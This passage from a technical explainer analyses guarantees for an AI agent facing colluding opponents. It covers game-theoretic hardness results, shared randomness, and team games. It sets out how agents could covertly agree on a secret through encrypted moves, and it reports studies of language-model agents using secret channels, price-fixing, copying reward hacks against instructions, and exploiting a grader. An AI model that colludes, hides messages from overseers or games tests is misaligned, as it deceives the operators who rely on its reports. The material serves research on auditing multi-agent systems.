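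For the minmax value, however, FPT ≠ W[1] still rules out only algorithms that run in time F(k) · n^c. Molter lists problems for which the assumption also rules out time n^o(k), such as Dominating Set, but k-clique is not among them. Reducing from Dominating Set instead is unlikely to help, at least for payoffs of 0 and 1. Dominating Set is complete for W[2], which is believed to be larger than W[1], so a suitable reduction would show that the two classes are equal.

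Of the replacement assumptions, the k×k Clique Hypothesis recovers the most bounds but is the least tested. Szeider proposed it on October 30, 2026, to preserve bounds that had just lost their support. The Satisfiability Hypothesis is 36 years old, but an algorithm that improved the exponent from nearly n to n^0.99 would refute it. It is therefore safer to claim that a fixed-parameter algorithm is unlikely than that the exponent must be proportional to k.

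### Constant error without planted cliques

Besides planted cliques, there is other evidence against a fast method with constant error. Eickmeyer and colleagues also give a reduction from the problem of finding a good ε-equilibrium in a two-player game, meaning an approximate equilibrium with error ε in which the players' average payoff is high.

The reduction turns the two players into the coalition and adds an agent that audits them. One of the agent's actions gives it a payoff of 1 minus the players' average payoff. Each of its other actions corresponds to a player and an alternative action for that player, and gives the agent a fixed amount, say 0.15, plus whatever that player would gain by switching.

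- If the two-player game has a 0.05-equilibrium with an average payoff above 0.8, the opponents can play it. The agent then gets less than 0.2 from the welfare action and at most 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.2 from any other.
- If it has no 0.1-equilibrium with an average payoff above 0.75, the agent can always get at least 0.25. Either the average payoff is at most 0.75, or some player could gain more than 0.1 by switching.

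The gap of 0.05 becomes 0.025 after rescaling, because the switching payoffs span a range of 2.

Braverman and colleagues showed that finding good approximate equilibria takes quasi-polynomial time under the Exponential Time Hypothesis. They turn a 3-SAT formula of size s into a two-player game with about N = 2^√s actions, ignoring smaller factors in the exponent. If the formula has a solution, the game has an equilibrium with an average payoff of 1. Otherwise, the average payoff in every approximate equilibrium is below 1 by at least a constant. Applying the auditing reduction to this game gives a three-player game whose minmax value differs by a constant between the two cases.

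Most of this still holds after the refutation. A polynomial-time method for the minmax value at that error would solve 3-SAT in roughly 2^√s time, which is much faster than the October algorithms and would contradict the Satisfiability Hypothesis. The theorem of Brunner and colleagues covers reductions that take roughly 2^√s time, and here it rules out even a running time of N to the power (log N)^0.99. Computing the minmax value to within a small constant error therefore still takes almost quasi-polynomial time, under an assumption about worst-case inputs rather than random ones.

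However, Braverman and colleagues prove their result only for some small constant error. *Inapproximability Results for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani, 2016) extends it to ε-equilibria for every ε below 1/8, but the proof requires total payoffs within about 0.002 of the best possible, and the corresponding minmax error would be smaller still. A fast method with an error of 0.01 would therefore contradict the planted clique assumption but, as far as these reductions show, not the Satisfiability Hypothesis.

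Finding the opponents' strategies can be hard even when the value is known. If the welfare action is removed from the auditing game and the fixed amount is set to 0, the agent's best payoff is the most that either player of the original game could gain by switching strategies. The minmax value is 0 because every two-player game has a Nash equilibrium, but an attack that holds the agent to ε is an ε-equilibrium of that game. Rubinstein proved in 2016 that finding one takes quasi-polynomial time for some constant ε, assuming that the path-following problem behind PPAD takes nearly exponential time. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* that the new 3-SAT algorithms do not contradict this assumption, because it already allows savings of that size.

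In the table below, k stands for the clique size in the reduction, so the agent has 2k actions.

| What no algorithm can do | Assumption | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate the minmax value within 1/n^ε in polynomial time | P ≠ NP | Open |
| Approximate it within a constant below about 0.19 in polynomial time | Planted cliques are hard to detect | Unproved; the 3-SAT algorithms do not apply directly |
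| Approximate it within some much smaller constant in polynomial time | Satisfiability Hypothesis, formerly the Exponential Time Hypothesis | Old assumption false, replacement open |
| Find near-optimal attacks within a small constant in polynomial time | The PPAD path problem takes nearly exponential time | Open |
| Approximate it within 1/(4k²) in time F(k) · n^c | FPT ≠ W[1] | Open |
| Approximate it within 1/(4k²) in time n^(k^0.99) | Satisfiability Hypothesis | Open |
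| Approximate it within 1/(4k²) in time F(k) · n^o(k) | k×k Clique Hypothesis, formerly the Exponential Time Hypothesis | Old assumption false, replacement open since October 2026 |

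## Shared randomness in the coalition and in the deployment

Every hardness result for the minmax value assumes the opponents draw their actions independently. If they can share hidden random bits, the worst case is the security value, which is easy to compute. An operator who wants to promise more than the security value therefore needs a reason to believe the opponents cannot share such bits.

### What a shared coin is worth

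The two-letter game extends to any number of sellers. With m sellers, the buyer's order fails only if all m avoid the platform it chose. If the sellers choose independently, the probability that all of them pick A times the probability that all of them pick B is a product of m terms of the form p(1 − p). Each term is at most 1/4, so the smaller of the two probabilities is at most 2^(−m). A buyer that knows the sellers' probabilities can therefore get at least 1 − 2^(−m), and sellers who each toss a fair coin hold it to exactly that. If the sellers secretly share one fair coin instead, they hold the buyer to 1/2 for any m.

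| Sellers | Buyer's payoff, separate coins | Buyer's payoff, one shared coin |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.5 |

Basilico and colleagues proved a general limit on this gap. Call 1 minus the agent's payoff the coalition's winnings. If each of m opponents has n actions, a coordinated coalition can win at most n^(m−1) times as much as an independent one. To see why, take the best coordinated plan. Let the first opponent keep the probabilities that the plan gives to its own actions, and let each of the others choose uniformly among its n actions. If the plan used some combination of actions with probability P, the first opponent plays its part with probability at least P, and the others complete the combination with probability 1/n^(m−1). The coalition therefore keeps at least that fraction of its winnings, whatever the agent does.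 In terms of the two values,

minmax value ≤ 1 − (1 − security value) / n^(m−1).

An analyst who has solved the linear program can therefore bound how much assuming independence could add to the security value. In the purchasing game with two shops and a marketplace, the security value is 0.36 and each seller has two actions, so the minmax value is at most 1 − 0.64/2 = 0.68. The actual minmax value is 0.45. In the two-letter game, the minmax value equals this upper bound for every m.

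Schulman and Vazirani proved the same limit with a conversion that treats all the opponents alike. They also found that a more obvious conversion, in which every opponent keeps its own probabilities from the shared plan, gives no limit. For example, suppose the plan sends both sellers to B on one order in a hundred. If each seller independently picks B at that rate, they are both there on only one order in ten thousand.

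The gap can cover most of the payoff range even with two opponents. Suppose each opponent names a number from 1 to 100, and the agent guesses a number. The agent gets 0 if the opponents' numbers match and its guess is wrong, and 1 otherwise. If the opponents share a random number and both name it, the agent's expected payoff is 0.01. Opponents who must randomize separately do best when each tosses a coin to choose between the same two numbers, because spreading over more numbers makes matches rarer. The agent's expected payoff is then 0.75.

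### How separate agents come to share random bits

To do the most damage they can, the opponents need random bits that they all share and the agent cannot see. The simplest source is a shared secret key. Two selling agents from the same vendor could feed the key and the order number into a *pseudorandom function*, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. Their choices would then match on every order without their exchanging any messages.

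Copies of one model often make the same choice without any key. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, and 18 gave their first code branch the same name. Thomas Schelling argued that people coordinate without talking by choosing a *focal point*, an option that stands out for reasons other than its payoff. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) studies the same ability in language models. In *More than Independent* (2026), one copy of a model has an answer that a rule forbids it to pass on, and another copy is looking for that answer. They share an empty wiki and can meet there only if both happen to pick the same page title. The experiments use groups of 2 to 128 copies. Once a page has some notes on it, copies follow the precedent. The more notes a copy of Gemma 3 27B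 had read, the more often it posted its own.

Agents can make the same choice without sharing a source of randomness. If each of Anthropic's agents had separately picked that branch name with probability 0.6, about 18 of 30 would have chosen it, so the result fits independent draws from a very lopsided distribution. A lopsided distribution also helps the protected agent. If both sellers nearly always avoid platform A because A comes first to mind, the buyer can order on B.

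Copies become dangerous when they read something variable that the agent cannot see. Suppose two selling agents get the same private market bulletin each morning. Half of the bulletins make each seller pick A with probability 0.9, and the other half make each pick B with probability 0.9. Both sellers then pick A with probability (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, and likewise for B, so the buyer gets 0.59 from either platform. Each seller still picks A half of the time, so an observer who studied only one of them could not tell its choices from fair coin flips.

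### Agreeing on a secret in public

The opponents can create a shared secret even in full view of the agent, as Halpern, Pass and Seeman showed in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*. They accept the hardness proofs of Borgs and colleagues but dispute the conclusion that equilibria of repeated games are hard to find. They model the players as polynomial-time programs that can remember earlier computations, and they assume public-key encryption that such programs cannot break. The players can communicate only through their moves in the game.

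Suppose a buyer and two sellers have agreed on a schedule of actions and the buyer departs from it. The sellers respond in four steps:

1. The first seller generates a public key and a private key. It spells out the public key in its moves, one bit per round, treating some of its actions as 0 and the rest as 1.
2. The second seller draws a random seed, encrypts it with that public key and spells out the encrypted seed in the same way.
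3. The first seller decrypts the seed with its private key.
4. From then on, both sellers apply a pseudorandom function to the seed and the round number. The output tells them which combination of actions to play from the best coordinated punishment.

With a 256-bit key and an encrypted seed of 400 bits, for example, the sellers would need 656 rounds to set this up, after which they hold the buyer to within a negligible amount of its security value. Since the coordinated punishment can be found with a linear program, the players can compute an approximate equilibrium of the repeated game in polynomial time. Gossner described a similar strategy in 2000 for three players who do not discount later rounds, but did not discuss how hard it is to find.

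The result depends on the buyer's limited computing power. Each seller's moves depend only on its own secrets and the public history, so the two sellers' draws are independent given that history. A buyer that knew the sellers' programs and had unlimited computing power could work out each seller's probabilities for the next round and would still get at least 3/4 per round in the two-letter game. A real buyer would have to break the encryption to work out those probabilities.

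The sellers need to have agreed on the protocol, but not on a secret. Learned agents are unlikely to find the protocol by accident. *More than Independent* cites earlier work in which copies of a model were much worse at agreeing when they had to choose one exact scheme for hiding messages. But a vendor could write the protocol into its agents, and agents that can write code could run it if one of them proposed it.

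### Collusion and copying among language-model agents

Language-model agents readily use private channels. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), agents in a competitive game could accept a secret channel to another player. Those that accepted used it to share private information and name targets. They also promised, without being prompted, to protect each other's plays. In about 12% of their messages, they told their partner about a bluff.

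Anthropic gave between three and eight pricing agents identical costs and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still colluded by matching each other's prices to the penny on a public listings board. Collusion seemed harder with more sellers in the earlier DeepSeek simulations, but these results suggest operators should not count on a crowded market to prevent it.

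These experiments give good evidence that agents will coordinate, but weaker evidence that they will share hidden randomness, because sellers can openly hold a price without drawing random bits. A private channel matters more for the worst case, because an agent that can send "let's both avoid A this time" can also send a random seed.

Agents' actions can also become dependent on each other without the agents meaning to collude. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents from six frontier models. The agents were given programming problems with one faulty test that only code written to cheat could pass, and their instructions forbade cheating. Among agents running GPT-5.6-Luna, 7% cheated when working alone, 94% when a shared record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, and 4% when the record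 held only honest work.

Marking the cheat as rejected gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but of the 172 agents that then saw them, 59 still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A warning from an honest teammate helped, but 82% of agents still cheated after seeing an accepted cheat.

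The effect varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than a GPT model, so the ranking may depend on the task. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. When the networks moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

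Import AI (2026) describes a similar episode in which nobody planted a cheat. In a Google DeepMind simulation, 100 agents worked together on 71 open mathematics problems. After they had correctly solved 37, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. A way to exploit it spread through a shared library, and within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the other 34.

In these cases the agents copied something visible, and a protected agent that could read the same record could have anticipated them. The record would work like a secret coin only if the protected agent could not see it. But the results undermine one natural argument for independence, which is to test each opponent alone and multiply the probabilities. An analyst who tested Vaid's agents one at a time would have estimated a 0.07², or about 0.5%, chance that two of them both cheat. If both had seen an accepted cheat, the chance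 would have been closer to 90%. Anderson likewise concludes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that safety properties of single agents often fail to carry over to groups. The paper draws on three real incidents, including one in which a swarm of OpenAI agents secretly coordinated to hack another company.

### What could justify assuming independence

An operator with records of past play can test for correlation by comparing how often each combination of actions occurred with the product of the actions' separate frequencies. Counting matches alone can mislead, because two sellers who each pick A 72% of the time will match on about 60% of orders without any coordination. If both pick each letter half the time, about 210 orders are enough to tell a match rate of 60% from one of 50%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing the difference.

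A small remaining correlation between the opponents can push the agent's best-response payoff only slightly below the minmax value. If no event's probability under their joint behaviour differs by more than d from its probability under independent play, the payoff is at least the minmax value minus d.

Such a test covers only the past. Sellers who plan to coordinate on a few large orders can draw separately until those orders arrive. They can also set up a shared secret during the test, since a suitable encryption scheme makes the bits they send look like fair coin tosses. *Colosseum* (2026) audits groups of language-model agents by measuring how far a coalition moves the result from the group's common objective. This audit can reveal collusion that nobody spotted in the messages, but only after it has affected the outcome.

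Conflicting interests within a coalition limit what it can do with shared randomness, but they do not make its members independent. Zhang (2026), in *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities*, studies teams whose members have different payoffs. In one example, two members would earn 6 each if both backed down, but either could get 7 by standing firm alone, so backing down together is not an equilibrium. A mediator that privately recommends actions to each member can find a plan that both will follow, which earns them 10.5 in total, compared with about 9.3 in their best equilibrium without a mediator. An operator who relied on conflicting interests would also need to know the sellers' payoffs.

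The best evidence comes from controlling how the opponents randomise. A trading platform could make each seller post its probabilities before the buyer chooses, and then draw each seller's action with a separate generator that no seller can read or influence. Sellers could still agree on what to post, but the buyer would see those probabilities and could best-respond to them. This would guarantee the buyer an expected payoff of at least the minmax value, which is 3/4 in the two-letter game.

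In an open market, a buyer cannot inspect the sellers' code, keys or private messages. An operator there should certify only the security value, even if evidence of the sellers' independence gives reason to expect a higher payoff.

### What an agent can secure by learning

An agent that meets the same opponents many times can learn from their behaviour. The standard guarantee for such a learner bounds its *regret*, the total payoff of the best single action in hindsight minus the learner's own total. A learner is *no-regret* if its average regret per round shrinks to zero whatever the opponents do.

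One such method, multiplicative weights, keeps a weight for each action and plays each action with probability proportional to its weight. After every round, it multiplies each weight by a factor that grows with the payoff its action would have earned in that round. With k actions and T rounds, a well-chosen factor keeps the expected average regret to at most √(ln k / (2T)).

This secures the security value on average, even against a coordinated coalition that adapts to the learner. Over the T rounds, the coalition has used each combination of actions some fraction of the time. These fractions form one coordinated mixed strategy, and against any such strategy some action earns at least the security value. The best action in hindsight therefore earned at least that much per round, and the learner falls short of it only by its regret. For the purchasing agent, whose three actions have a security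 value of 0.36, the guaranteed average is:

| Orders | Largest average regret | Guaranteed average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.074 | 0.286 |
| 1,000 | 0.023 | 0.337 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.353 |

The buyer doesn't need the payoff table in advance, but after each order it must find out what all three actions would have earned. If it sees only the result of its own order, it needs a different method, whose regret is larger. Playing the linear program's strategy on every order guarantees 0.36 from the start, so learning helps only if the sellers are not fully hostile or fail to adapt. If both sellers in the two-letter game always pick A, the learner's average payoff approaches 1, compared with 1/2 for a buyer that keeps tossing a coin.

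The learner also secures the minmax value, but only if the opponents draw their actions independently from fixed probabilities. Some single action then earns at least the minmax value in every round, so the learner's average payoff approaches or exceeds that value.

Even if the sellers draw independently, a learning buyer is not guaranteed the minmax value of 3/4 unless the sellers' probabilities are also fixed. Suppose the sellers know the learning method and see all past orders. Each can then calculate how likely the buyer is to choose A on the next order, and both can avoid the more likely platform. They use no random bits and share only the public history, but they hold the buyer's expected payoff to at most 1/2 on every order. The same attack works against any rule for choosing the buyer's probabilities that the sellers can compute, however sophisticated. An operator whose agent learns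 from experience should therefore still certify the security value minus the regret.

A no-regret learner may not be the best choice even against other learners. Borgs and colleagues showed that, under their hardness assumption, no efficient general-purpose strategy for games with three or more players is always a best reply when everyone else uses it too.

### When the deployment is a team

So far, a single agent has faced several opponents. If an operator instead runs several agents against one opponent, the lack of shared randomness hurts the operator.

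Suppose an intruder chooses one of two gates, and two AI-controlled guards each choose a gate to watch. The guards stop the intruder only if both are at its gate. If each guard tosses its own coin, they stop the intruder with probability 1/4. They cannot guarantee more while choosing independently, by the same calculation as in the two-letter game. If they secretly share one coin, they always choose the same gate and stop the intruder with probability 1/2.

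The *team-maxmin value* is the highest payoff a team can guarantee when its members randomise separately. If the intruder's payoff is 1 minus the team's, this value equals 1 minus the intruder's minmax value, so the two are equally hard to compute. Finding the team's best plan is therefore NP-hard.

Certification, however, becomes much easier. For a single agent, a set of opponents' strategies gave only an upper bound on the minmax value. Here the set of strategies is the deployment's own plan, so it gives a guarantee. A third party can calculate that guarantee by multiplying the members' probabilities, finding the team's expected payoff against each of the intruder's actions and taking the smallest. If one guard watches gate A with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4, both are at A with probability 0.24 and both at B with probability 0.24, so the plan is certified at 0.24.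 This certificate is valid even if nobody knows that another plan could achieve 0.25.

Methods for finding attacks on a single agent can therefore also be used to find guarantees. An operator can improve one member's strategy at a time with a linear program, stop at any point and certify the result. It helps to try several starting points, because two guards who always watch gate A guarantee 0, and neither can improve this by changing strategy alone. The conversion of Basilico and colleagues provides a starting point with a known minimum quality. For the two guards, it guarantees 1/4 before any further improvement.

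Giving the team a shared secret is usually better. Each guard can apply a pseudorandom function to a secret key and the round number, as the colluding sellers did. The team then acts as one player whose best plan can be found with a linear program, and its guarantee doubles to 1/2. The certificate must state that the key stays secret, because an intruder who learns it can always choose the other gate. If one guard loses count of the rounds, its choices no longer match its partner's and the guarantee falls back to about 1/4.

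Running two copies of the same model is a poor substitute for a key. Suppose the operator asks each copy to pick a gate at random, and each picks A with probability 0.8 because A comes first. Both guards are at B with probability only 0.04, and an intruder with a copy of the model can exploit this without any secret information. The draws should come from a random number generator outside the model.

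Sometimes only part of a coalition can share a source of randomness. *Dicey Games* (Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini, 2026) studies three players who must all match an opponent's choice of heads or tails.

| Who shares a random source | Team's guarantee |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.125 |
| One pair | 0.25 |
| Each pair has its own source | about 0.278 |
| All three | 0.5 |

In the third row, each pair of players shares a random number between 0 and 1 that the third player cannot see, so each player sees two numbers. A player plays heads if both are at least 0.347 and tails otherwise. All three play heads if none of the three numbers is below 0.347, which happens with probability 0.653³, or 0.278. All three play tails if at least two of the numbers are below 0.347, because every player then sees at least one of them. This also happens with probability 0.278. Brice and colleagues prove that no other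 strategy does better.

Three guards don't need this trick if each pair can exchange messages, because one guard can send a seed to the other two before play begins. A coalition can do the same, so auditors who find no channel common to all three sellers can't rule out full coordination if each pair could talk. Even without messages, pairwise sources of randomness let three sellers in the letter game hold the buyer to 0.722 instead of 0.875.

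If both sides are teams without shared randomness, the side that commits first is at a disadvantage because its members cannot coordinate and the other side can respond to its probabilities. Schulman and Vazirani give a game that shows the full effect. Each member of the two teams picks 0 or 1. A team whose members all agree beats one whose members do not, two divided teams tie, and two united teams play matching pennies. With two members per team and payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, a team that commits first can guarantee only 1/4, while one that commits last can get 3/4. If both teams have secret shared coins, the value is 1/2 in either order.

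## Games played over time with private information

In a one-shot game, an operator can treat a coalition that shares hidden random bits as one opponent and analyse it easily with a linear program. This no longer works when players move in sequence and see different things, because members who share only random bits agreed on in advance do not know what the others have just observed. Even finding the worst that such a coalition can do to a fixed policy is NP-hard. An operator can still compute a valid guarantee quickly by assuming that the members share everything they see, but this guarantee may be far below the true worst-case payoff.

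### Game trees and information sets

A *game tree*, or extensive-form game, has a branching point for each decision and each random event, and a payoff at the end of every path. An *information set* is a group of decision points that a player cannot tell apart when it moves, so it must act the same way at all of them. A *policy* gives the probability of each action at each of the player's information sets.

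Suppose the order in the two-letter game can leak. The buyer orders on platform A or B. Each seller learns the buyer's choice with probability 1/2, independently of the other, and does not know whether the other seller has learned it. Each seller then withdraws its stock from one platform, and the order fails if both have withdrawn from the platform the buyer chose. The tree has 32 endings. Each seller has three information sets, in which it knows the order is on A, knows it is on B, or does not know which platform the buyer chose.

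A player has *perfect recall* if it never forgets what it has seen or done. Each seller has perfect recall, but the pair treated as one player does not, because when the second seller moves, the combined player no longer knows what the first one learned. Li, Zanuttini and Ventos (2025) call this situation multi-agent perfect recall in *The Complexity of Pure Maxmin Strategies in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games*. Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* that games between teams are equivalent to games between players without perfect recall, so hardness results for one also apply to the other.

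If the buyer chooses its platform with a fair coin, its order always fails when both sellers know where it is, which happens with probability 1/4. Otherwise at least one seller has to guess, so the order fails at most half the time. The buyer therefore gets at least 3/8. If the sellers guess using one shared hidden coin, the buyer gets exactly 3/8, so the security value is 0.375. If they guess with separate coins, the buyer gets 7/16, or about 0.44, which is the minmax value.

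Li and colleagues note that deterministic policies are easier to predict and verify, though they generally guarantee less. In the leak game, deterministic policies guarantee nothing, because if the sellers expect an order on A, both can withdraw from A without needing a leak.

### Checking a fixed policy

In a one-shot game, an analyst checks a fixed strategy by computing its payoff in every column of the table. In a game tree, each column is a joint plan that specifies every opponent's action at each of its information sets. The leak game has 64 joint plans. If each seller could receive any of 20 private signals, the tree might have only 3,200 endings, but there would be about a trillion joint plans.

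*Team Belief DAG* (Zhang, Farina and Sandholm, 2022) gives a short proof that no polynomial-time algorithm handles every case unless P equals NP. The proof turns a 3-SAT formula into a game where two teammates form the coalition and the protected agent has a fixed policy of picking one of the formula's clauses at random. The first teammate sees the clause and names one of its variables. The second sees only the variable and calls it true or false. The agent gets 0 if this value satisfies the clause and 1 otherwise.

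The second opponent's plan must give each variable one value, regardless of which condition the variable came from, so the plan is an assignment of values to the formula's variables. For each condition, the first opponent can then name a variable whose value satisfies it, if there is one. The coalition's best response therefore reduces the agent's payoff to the smallest share of conditions that any assignment leaves unsatisfied, which is 0 if the formula has a solution.

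Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas that have a solution from those in which no assignment satisfies much more than 7/8 of the conditions. So unless P equals NP, no fast method can tell whether this fixed policy earns 0 or almost 1/8. With 1,000 conditions, the tree has only 6,000 endings.

This result is stronger than those for one-shot games because it assumes only P ≠ NP, while the earlier evidence against a fast method with a constant error depended on the hardness of finding planted cliques or on the Satisfiability Hypothesis. Shared random bits make no difference, because one of the coalition's best responses to a fixed policy is always a deterministic plan.

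Zhang and colleagues trace the result to two earlier papers. In 1992 Koller and Megiddo proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a player with imperfect recall can guarantee a given payoff in a two-player zero-sum game written out as an explicit tree. In 2001 Chu and Halpern showed that finding the best joint strategy is NP-hard even for players who all want the same thing and face no opponent. According to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011), Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis had already found this kind of hardness in a simple two-agent problem with few actions, two for one agent and three for the other.

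Zhang and colleagues also determine how hard these games are when both sides are teams. The table describes the problem of deciding whether a team can secure a given payoff, up to a very small error.

| Opposing side | Team shares random bits | Team members randomise separately |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with perfect recall | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Another team of the same kind | Δ₂ᴾ-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |

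Δ₂ᴾ contains the problems that a computer could solve in polynomial time if it could call a solver for NP problems. Σ₂ᴾ contains the problems for which a computer with such a solver could check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Researchers believe Σ₂ᴾ is larger, so an operator who runs several agents with separate information against a coalition probably faces a harder computation than one who runs a single agent.

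### Games described by states

A game tree with many rounds is impractical to write out. A *stochastic game*, or Markov game, uses a list of states instead. In each round the players choose actions, and the current state and their actions determine the payoffs and the probabilities of the next state. This description can be far smaller than the tree it represents.

Suppose the protected agent's policy is fixed and depends only on the current state. The agent is then part of the environment, and finding the coalition's best response is a planning problem. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, compare three versions of this problem, with fewer rounds than states:

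| What the planners observe | Name of the problem | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The full state | Markov decision process (MDP) | P-complete |
| Partial information, the same for all | Partially observable MDP | PSPACE-complete |
| Partial information, different for each | Decentralised partially observable MDP | NEXP-complete for two or more agents |

P-complete problems have polynomial-time algorithms. NEXP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. Mathematicians have proved that P and NEXP differ, so the last problem has no polynomial-time algorithm even if P equals NP. Bernstein and colleagues expect the worst cases to take doubly exponential time.

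Their proof uses the problem of tiling a grid so that neighbouring tiles follow given rules. The environment picks two squares at random, one binary digit at a time, and shows each agent only one of them. Each agent then names a tile for its square. The agents lose a point if they name different tiles for the same square, or rule-breaking tiles for neighbouring squares. To be sure of never losing a point, both must follow the same valid tiling of the whole grid. For a grid about a million squares wide, the game lasts about 80 rounds, but each agent's policy must cover about a trillion squares. The state stays small because it records only how the two squares are related, not where they are.

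*Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* reports that the problem is NP-complete if each agent's actions affect only its own part of the environment and its own observations, and if the agents' observations together reveal the full state. It is not known whether the problem is easier than NEXP-complete without the second condition. Competing sellers are unlikely to meet even the first condition, since one seller's price usually affects another's orders.

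### Pooling the coalition's information

An operator can avoid the team problem by assuming that every member of the coalition immediately learns whatever any other member sees. The members can ignore the extra information, so they can still do everything they could before. The agent can therefore guarantee at least as much against the real coalition as against this pooled one, whether or not the real members share random bits.

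The pooled coalition is one player with perfect recall. If the protected agent also has perfect recall, the game is an ordinary two-player zero-sum game. Miltersen and Sørensen explain in *Computing sequential equilibria for two-player games* that Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel's linear program for such games avoids listing every plan. An agent with 20 information sets and two actions at each can have about a million plans, but the program needs only about 40 unknowns to describe its policy.

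These unknowns are the probabilities x(s) that the agent makes each sequence s of its own choices. The program also has an unknown v(J) for each of the coalition's information sets J. It stands for the lowest payoff the coalition can cause from there, weighted by the probability that chance and the agent's choices lead there. If the coalition moves at least once on every path, the program is

maximise Σ v(J) over the coalition's first information sets

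subject to v(J) ≤ r(J, b) + Σ v(J′) for every J and every action b available there,

x(∅) = 1, x(s) = Σ x(s, a) at each of the agent's information sets, and x ≥ 0.

Here r(J, b) is the weighted payoff from endings that follow action b without another move by the coalition. The sum of v(J′) is over the coalition's information sets that can come next. The condition x(s) = Σ x(s, a) divides the probability of reaching a decision among the actions available there. The program's size grows in proportion to the size of the tree.

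In the leak game, the pooled sellers learn the buyer's order with probability 3/4, and then they can always make it fail. If nothing leaks, they have to guess. Let x be the probability that the buyer orders on A, and let v be the contribution of the no-leak case to the buyer's expected payoff. The program reduces to maximizing v subject to v ≤ x/4 and v ≤ (1 − x)/4. The best choice is x = 1/2, which guarantees the buyer 1/8.

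| What the sellers share | Buyer's value |
|---|---|
| Nothing (minmax value) | 0.4375 |
| Hidden random bits | 0.375 |
| Hidden random bits and everything they see | 0.125 |

The pooled bound is 0.25 below the 0.375 that the buyer can guarantee. In general, if each seller learns the order with probability q, the real guarantee is (1 − q²)/2 and the pooled bound is (1 − q)²/2. The difference is q(1 − q), which is largest at q = 1/2. At q = 0.1, the operator could certify only 0.405 with the pooled bound, although the real guarantee is 0.495.

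Pooling can also reduce the guarantee to 0. Suppose the platform sends each seller one digit, 0 or 1, and the two digits match if the order is on A and differ if it is on B. Each digit alone is equally likely to be 0 or 1 on either platform, so it reveals nothing about where the order is. Sellers who cannot compare digits can do no better than ignore them and act on a shared coin toss, so a buyer that tosses its own coin still gets 1/2. Sellers who pool their digits always know the platform, and the guarantee falls to 0.

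In other games the pooling bound is exact. Carminati and colleagues describe a signalling game in which chance draws a bit and only the first opponent sees it. That opponent sends one public bit, and then the second opponent and the protected agent each guess the hidden bit. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agent gets 0 if it is wrong and the second opponent is right, and 1 otherwise. Without a shared coin, the opponents cannot push the agent's payoff below 3/4. With a secret shared coin, the first opponent sends the true bit on heads and the false bit on tails. The second opponent can decode the message but the agent learns nothing from it, so the agent's payoff falls to 1/2. Pooling the opponents' information also gives 1/2, because an agent that guesses at random is right half the time.

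The bound is therefore too pessimistic only if the coalition's members cannot share what they see in time to act on it. If the sellers in the leak game could exchange one encrypted message before moving, 0.125 would be the buyer's true value. To certify 0.375, an operator needs evidence that no such message can get through, which is hard to provide in an open market.

Pooling also makes it easy to check a fixed policy. The analyst works backwards from the game's endings, choosing the most harmful action at each of the pooled coalition's information sets. Because the policy is fixed, this works even if the protected agent forgets things, as a language model does when old text no longer fits in its context window. But the time still depends on the size of the tree. For a game described by states, pooling reduces the problem only from NEXP-complete to PSPACE-complete. Letting the coalition see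 the full state makes the problem solvable in polynomial time, but lowers the bound further. In the leak game, the sellers would then always see the order, and the bound would be 0.

### Computing the value without pooling

Carminati and colleagues find the exact value against a coalition that shares random bits but cannot communicate during play. Their method adds an imaginary coordinator who knows only what every member knows. In poker, the coordinator for two colluding players sees the bets but not their cards. Before one of them moves, the coordinator gives an instruction for every hand that player might hold, such as "bet with a king, otherwise pass". The coordinator then uses the player's action to infer which hands are still possible.

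The colluders don't need to send messages, because each can work out the coordinator's instructions from the public bets and from random bits agreed on beforehand. The coordinator has perfect recall, so standard methods for two-player games apply. The method merges situations that leave the same set of possibilities, which keeps the graph much smaller than a full tree of instructions.

The amount of computation depends on how much the members' private information differs. Carminati and colleagues measure this by a number k, which in the poker and dice games below is the number of possible private hands or rolls per member, added up over the coalition. If the tree has N points and at most b actions at each, the graph has at most N(b + 1)^(k + 1) links. Assuming FPT ≠ W[1], no algorithm runs in time F(k) times a fixed power of N, so the dependence on b cannot disappear entirely. Their paper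 also excludes running times of 2^o(k) times a polynomial, but that argument no longer holds because it relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which was proved false in October 2026.

The experiments compare this method with *column generation*, which starts with a few joint plans for the team and repeatedly uses an integer program to find the best new one to add. The table gives the total time each method takes to reach an error of 0.001 of the payoff range in two-against-one games.

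| Game | Points in the tree | k | Coordinator method | Column generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker, 8 ranks | 8,401 | 16 | 71 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| Kuhn poker, 12 ranks | 33,001 | 24 | Out of memory | 0.9 seconds |
| Liar's dice, four-sided dice | 524,225 | 8 | 86 seconds | 3.3 hours |
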